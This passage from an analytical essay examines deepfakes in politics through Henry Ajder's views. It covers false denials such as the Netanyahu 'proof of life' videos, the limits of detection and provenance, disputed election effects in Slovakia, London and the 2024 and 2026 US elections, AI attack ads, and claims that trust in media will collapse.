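Some of those who encouraged it had a motive. Mediaweek, citing the BBC, reports that hard-line Iranian media amplified the false claims, and many Iranians had no other source during an internet blackout. An enemy government could benefit if people believed that Israel's leader was dead, and individual accounts certainly gained views. The reporting does not show that Iran gained any military or political advantage. The harm to Netanyahu is easier to see, because he had to keep proving that he was alive. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted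 in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), said the case showed that the risk "cuts both ways". His group had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to urge Iranians to overthrow their government.

### Detection and provenance

Ajder has had ties to both main technical remedies, detection through Deeptrace and provenance through Adobe, which he has advised. Adobe is a founding member of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for recording where media came from.

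The Netanyahu videos show how detection can fail against a false accusation. GetReal Security, which Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in the café video, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed the videos. IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026) reproduced an X post saying the video was "78.9% likely" to be AI-generated. BOOM (2026) reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, wrongly classed the press briefing as AI-generated, citing the six fingers, and undercut fact-checks that had already settled the question.

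A person who wants to reject a video can also keep trying detectors until one labels it fake. Suppose each tool wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos and the tools err independently. Someone who runs a genuine video through ten of them has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real tools probably share some of their mistakes, which would lower the figure, but an honest expert still has to explain why one alarming score should not count.

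Provenance avoids some of this by recording a file's history instead of guessing it from the picture. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where the file came from and how it has changed. If someone later tampers with the file, it no longer matches its signature. By 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google had also promised labels or watermarks for AI-generated material from some of their own tools, according to Schiff and colleagues. These marks can expose a fake, but a video without one may be genuine or may come from a tool that doesn't add them. Farid found no watermark in the White House video, but that alone proved little.

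A genuine recording needs its own provenance record to answer a false denial. Smith (2025) reports in *Trump says the video of garbage bags* that the White House clip first appeared on a local Instagram account. A signed record from the camera could have directly answered the claim that the clip was "probably AI" by showing when it was filmed and that nobody had altered it since. The record could not have shown who threw the bag or why. Similarly, the finding that the Malaysian clips were authentic did not identify the men in them.

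Provenance would have helped Netanyahu less. A signature would have shown that his office released the video, but the sceptics already believed that, and they distrusted the office. Schiff and colleagues note that people also have to understand a label and trust whoever issued it. A watermark that nobody can remove or forge is not yet possible.

The café's pictures were useful because they came from outside the government. Fact-checkers can collect this kind of independent evidence. In one of their text experiments, Schiff and colleagues followed the politician's denial with a fact-check rejecting it, and the gain in support disappeared. But that gain had been only 0.08 standard deviations to begin with, and outside an experiment many people who accept a denial will never see the correction.

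## Ajder's caution about deepfakes and elections

Ajder has had doubts about election deepfakes for as long as he has warned about false denials. In October 2019, he complained that sensational speculation had overshadowed the real cases. At the time, 96% of the deepfakes his team had counted were pornographic, and his company knew of none used in a disinformation campaign.

By June 2024 the tools were far better and much of the world was voting. TechInformed asked Ajder whether Britain's coming general election would be its first "deepfake election", and he said that was fair. He meant that the technology was now mature and accessible, and that people were clearly using it in politics. Some were spreading disinformation, while others used it openly, as in memes of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, dancing. But he thought evidence was lacking that any of this would swing votes, and no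 study had concluded that an inflammatory deepfake had cost an MP a seat.

His other remarks that year were gloomier. He said political deepfakes now matched once-speculative fears, and he thought they might yet influence voters. He also feared "a complete breakdown in trust in all media". So between 2019 and 2024, he changed his mind much more about how widely people used deepfakes in politics than about whether the fakes decided elections.

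### The Khan audio

Ajder told TechInformed that voice audio is "by far the most potent deepfake type". His reasons were that a sound file contains less information than a video, and so fewer clues that it is forged, and that people are much better at judging what they see than what they hear. He cited no experiment for either point, and the experiments on false denials used text and video, so his ranking is an expert's judgement that still needs testing.

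His example was a fake recording of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, which spread in November 2023. In it, Khan seemed to call for pro-Palestinian marches on Remembrance Day, when Britain honours its war dead. Its maker presented it as a leaked secret recording, a format that Ajder said makes a clip harder for the media to verify.

Leaked audio of a private conversation can be hard to verify because, unlike with a public speech, there may be no other recording to compare it with. The person who leaked it has a reason to stay anonymous, and poor sound seems natural. The supposed speaker can deny it, but someone who had really said it would deny it too. Leaked audio therefore suits both forgers and politicians who want to disown a genuine recording.

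Ajder nevertheless doubted that the clip had affected the mayoral election. He thought it was aimed at people who already believed such things about Khan, and that it worked "to further validate and embolden their views". Khan had won another term the month before. That victory doesn't show how many votes the clip lost him, but Ajder's reasoning doesn't depend on the result, because a candidate can't lose the votes of people who were never going to support him. Such a clip can still make hostile people angrier, a harm that voting figures would not show, and Ajder said Khan was right to be concerned about that.

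### The 2020 and 2024 elections

The 2020 US presidential campaign produced few malicious deepfakes, despite two years of warnings that they were coming. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, the 2021 paper that misreported what the Gabonese soldiers believed, largely credits those warnings, which it argues made platforms, lawmakers and the public more alert. If that is right, the alarm Ajder complained about did some good. But the paper also notes that the technology was hard to get, and this alone might explain why there were so few deepfakes.

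That obstacle had largely gone by 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined every case in WIRED magazine's list of AI use in that year's elections around the world. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. These included parodies, chatbot errors, and a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

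For the other 39, they estimated the cost of making similar material without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. It never exceeded a few hundred dollars. One of the best-known cases was a New Hampshire robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the primary. An impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. They also cited the News Literacy Project, whose collection of misinformation about the US election contained seven times as many shallowfakes as AI-generated items.

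The list contains only cases that reporters noticed, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it may have many gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it covered a longer period. The cost estimates show that a forger could have managed without AI, but they don't show whether the forgeries worked. A few hundred dollars, which a political party could easily afford, would also soon add up for one person making dozens of clips a week.

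Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, explain why even a convincing fake may change few votes. They draw on decades of research into political persuasion, most of which found very small effects. One analysis combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated the average effect on people's choice of candidate at zero. In another experiment, researchers removed political ads from some Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. Simon and Altay also argue that people mostly seek out misinformation that fits what they already think, which is very close to Ajder's reasoning about Khan.

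This is good evidence about campaigning in general but only indirect evidence about deepfakes. Viewers know that an advertisement is one side's pitch, whereas a forged leak looks like evidence. Simon and Altay also limit their argument to broadly democratic systems, which excludes countries like Gabon. Still, anyone who says that a deepfake swung an election has to explain why it succeeded when professional campaigns with huge budgets usually fail.

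According to Calvet-Bademunt, who writes about free expression, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered the results of 2024 elections in countries including Britain and France.

### The dispute over Slovakia

People who think a deepfake has already decided an election usually point to Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary vote of September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the leading pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly said it was fake. But Slovak law prohibits the media from discussing election news just before a vote, and the clip went viral then. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military support for Ukraine. The clip had the features Ajder worries about, as a supposedly secret voice recording that came out when journalists could do least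 about it.

de Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, dispute that it swung the result. Much of the speculation began because Šimečka had seemed to lead in the exit polls. They reply that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, so the polls probably understated his vote.

The timing is an even bigger problem for the theory. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and by then the clip had been out for two days. Anyone it had turned against Šimečka would have voted for somebody else and could have told the pollster so. The clip may have cost him votes, but it can't explain why the exit polls and the count differed.

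De Nadal and Jančárik think Fico's message had a receptive audience long before the clip. Almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as their traditional Slavic brother, and only 18% trusted their government. Over half already believed false stories about election manipulation. That last figure could be used to argue either that the clip mattered or that it didn't, because people who expect fraud will find a recording of it believable, but many of them would have voted against Šimečka anyway.

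They don't conclude that the clip had no effect. It seems to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, and several prominent politicians shared it. Nobody has measured how many votes it changed, if any.

### What the studies could have missed

De Nadal and Jančárik also criticise the argument that misinformation matters little because few people see it. Researchers can't easily follow a clip into encrypted messaging apps, and most of the reassuring studies come from a limited range of countries. Even a small audience can have a large influence on politics if it is committed enough. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports a consensus that the fears of 2024 were significantly overblown, but adds that the finding may not apply to local elections and that a lack of data hampered the research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more generally that people are adding generative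 AI to already complex processes, so it is hard to trace any change in the outcome to the technology.

Sample size is another difficulty. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If a deepfake moved half a point of the vote in a close race, researchers would need about 157,000 people who had seen it and as many who hadn't to detect the effect reliably by the usual statistical standards. Almost no study of a real deepfake could manage this, yet half a point decides some elections. One experiment that Simon and Altay cite was large enough to detect effects of this kind. It delivered an eight-month advertising campaign to two million American voters and found small but real differences in turnout.

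So a small effect could have gone unmeasured, but the large effects that people predicted before 2024 are less likely to have. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, was more careful than most. In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* he wrote that it would "definitely" affect the results, but that nobody knew how significant the effect would be. This is probably true, but it would be true even if only a handful of votes changed. Ajder's claim that the evidence was lacking is easier to test, since one good study could overturn it.

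Sam Gregory of WITNESS is more worried, for a different reason. In 2019 he passed on Brazilian activists' fears about videos of police killings, which may come from a single phone and accuse powerful people. If the authorities dismissed such a video as fake, a study of national election results would not count the case. His account doesn't show how common this problem is, because he was reporting fears rather than counting cases. But it does show why Ajder's caution about elections should not reassure anyone about deepfakes in general.

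### The elections of 2025 and 2026

American campaigns used deepfakes openly in 2025. John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor of Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to debate him in person. In New York, Andrew Cuomo's mayoral campaign posted a deepfake advertisement about his main opponent and soon deleted it. Both men lost, as Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) recounts.

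Far more was spent on political ads that used AI before the midterm elections of November 2026 than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, put the total for the whole of the 2024 elections at an estimated $50,000. For the midterms, it searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports and had its own staff look for signs of AI. By early September it had found 164 ads, which had cost just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Republican candidates and their allies had paid for 80% of them, and 69% carried no disclaimer. By 11 October the count had reached 220 ads and $137 million, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026).

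The growth is striking, even though the group says it must have missed some ads. But Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $10 billion on advertising of all kinds by late October. The AI ads the project identified therefore made up only a little over 1% of that spending.

One of their main targets was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. His opponent, Ken Paxton, ran an ad in which a deepfake of Talarico rewrote the Book of Genesis to say that God was non-binary and defaced a Bible with crayon. The words echoed Talarico's real remarks, but the scene was absurd. Small print disclosed the use of AI 20 seconds into the ad. Talarico responded with an ad that accused Paxton and his allies of lying about his record. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical.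 Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) reports that another Talarico ad, which accused Paxton of "selling off Texas" for data centres, included the line "Made by humans, not AI".

Talarico won, and Republicans lost races up and down the ballot. These results can't show whether the AI-generated ads swayed voters, although the headline of NPR's account, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), treats the question as settled. Republicans did badly in many contests at once, so without the ads Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the ads annoyed people. Researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see them. The midterms do show that a heavily deepfaked candidate isn't bound to lose.

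Attack ads have a known sponsor, but in Canada researchers found a covert network of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers to stir up anger about the trade war with the United States. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) reports that the network began posting on 7 August 2026, around the time of several votes including Quebec's election, and that someone outside North America almost certainly runs it. Its 3,201 videos drew 22.1 million views, an average of about 6,900 each. View counts don't show how many people watched or how they voted, so they are not evidence that the network changed a result. But in 2019 Deeptrace could find no deepfake in a disinformation campaign, and that part of Ajder's original comparison is now badly out of date.

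### Fakes that don't hide it

In October 2025, after nationwide protests, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself as a fighter pilot dropping excrement on the demonstrators. Hardly anyone could have mistaken it for a real event. The New York Times' *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025) counted at least 62 posts of AI images or video on his Truth Social account since late 2022, at least 14 of which attacked opponents.

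Ajder told the newspaper that this was becoming an international form of political messaging. It is "designed to go viral, it's clearly fake", he said, and absurd in tone, but it often still carries a message. Political cartoons work in much the same way. The pilot video presents the protesters as deserving contempt, and viewers can enjoy and share that idea without believing the flight took place. Detectors and labels don't counter this kind of persuasion, because the audience already knows the video is fake.

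Some of the posts are not "clearly fake," though. When Trump shared an AI video of Barack Obama's arrest, some users asked whether it was real. Midterm ads from a pro-Republican group were even less clear. They showed the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments and did not disclose the use of AI, since Georgia law doesn't require disclosure. Viewers might take the ads as a joke about his spending on hair and makeup or as real footage of him in a salon. Ajder's remark also describes only the style of the openly artificial posts. How well they persuade anyone is unclear, because the newspaper counted them but did not test their effect.

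### How hype helps the denier

In August 2024 Trump accused Kamala Harris, his opponent for the presidency, of using AI to fake a photograph of the crowd that met her plane. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. Some users argued that the crowd should have been reflected in the side of the aircraft, but the plane was angled away from it. The Atlantic Council (2024) found it ironic that a real image was being called fake after the public had spent months hearing warnings about a surge of AI deception.

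If the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, as Chesney and Citron argued, then exaggerated warnings should make the next denial more believable. The experiment in which a general warning made people doubt a genuine clip of Mitt Romney supports this directly. Overstating the danger to elections would therefore do harm, so Ajder's caution follows from his worry about denial. The Harris case, however, shows only that Trump could make the accusation. He might have made it without the months of warnings, since politicians were arguing about crowd sizes long before AI.

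The two claims conflict when Ajder warns of "a complete breakdown in trust in all media". That prediction about deepfakes' effect on society is as sweeping as the ones he criticises other people for making about elections. By his own reasoning, the warning could also do some harm, because people who hear that all media may soon be untrustworthy have another reason to dismiss a genuine recording.

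This claim has better evidence in one respect. Experiments show that warnings and denials can lower people's belief in real material, whereas nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election. But the experiments measured doubts about particular clips and stories over minutes, and the words "complete" and "all" go far beyond that. Simon and Altay give a reason to expect a milder effect. People judge a video partly by who shares it, so a poor phone recording is more credible if the BBC vouches for it, and an unknown account doesn't gain the BBC's reputation by posting a better forgery.

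Trust in news and institutions has fallen in many places, but that doesn't show that deepfakes are responsible. In Slovakia, confidence in the media was at a historic low before the Šimečka clip appeared. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. His claim is more modest than Ajder's and fits the evidence better. A collapse of trust in all media remains about as speculative as the stolen elections Ajder has warned people not to assume.
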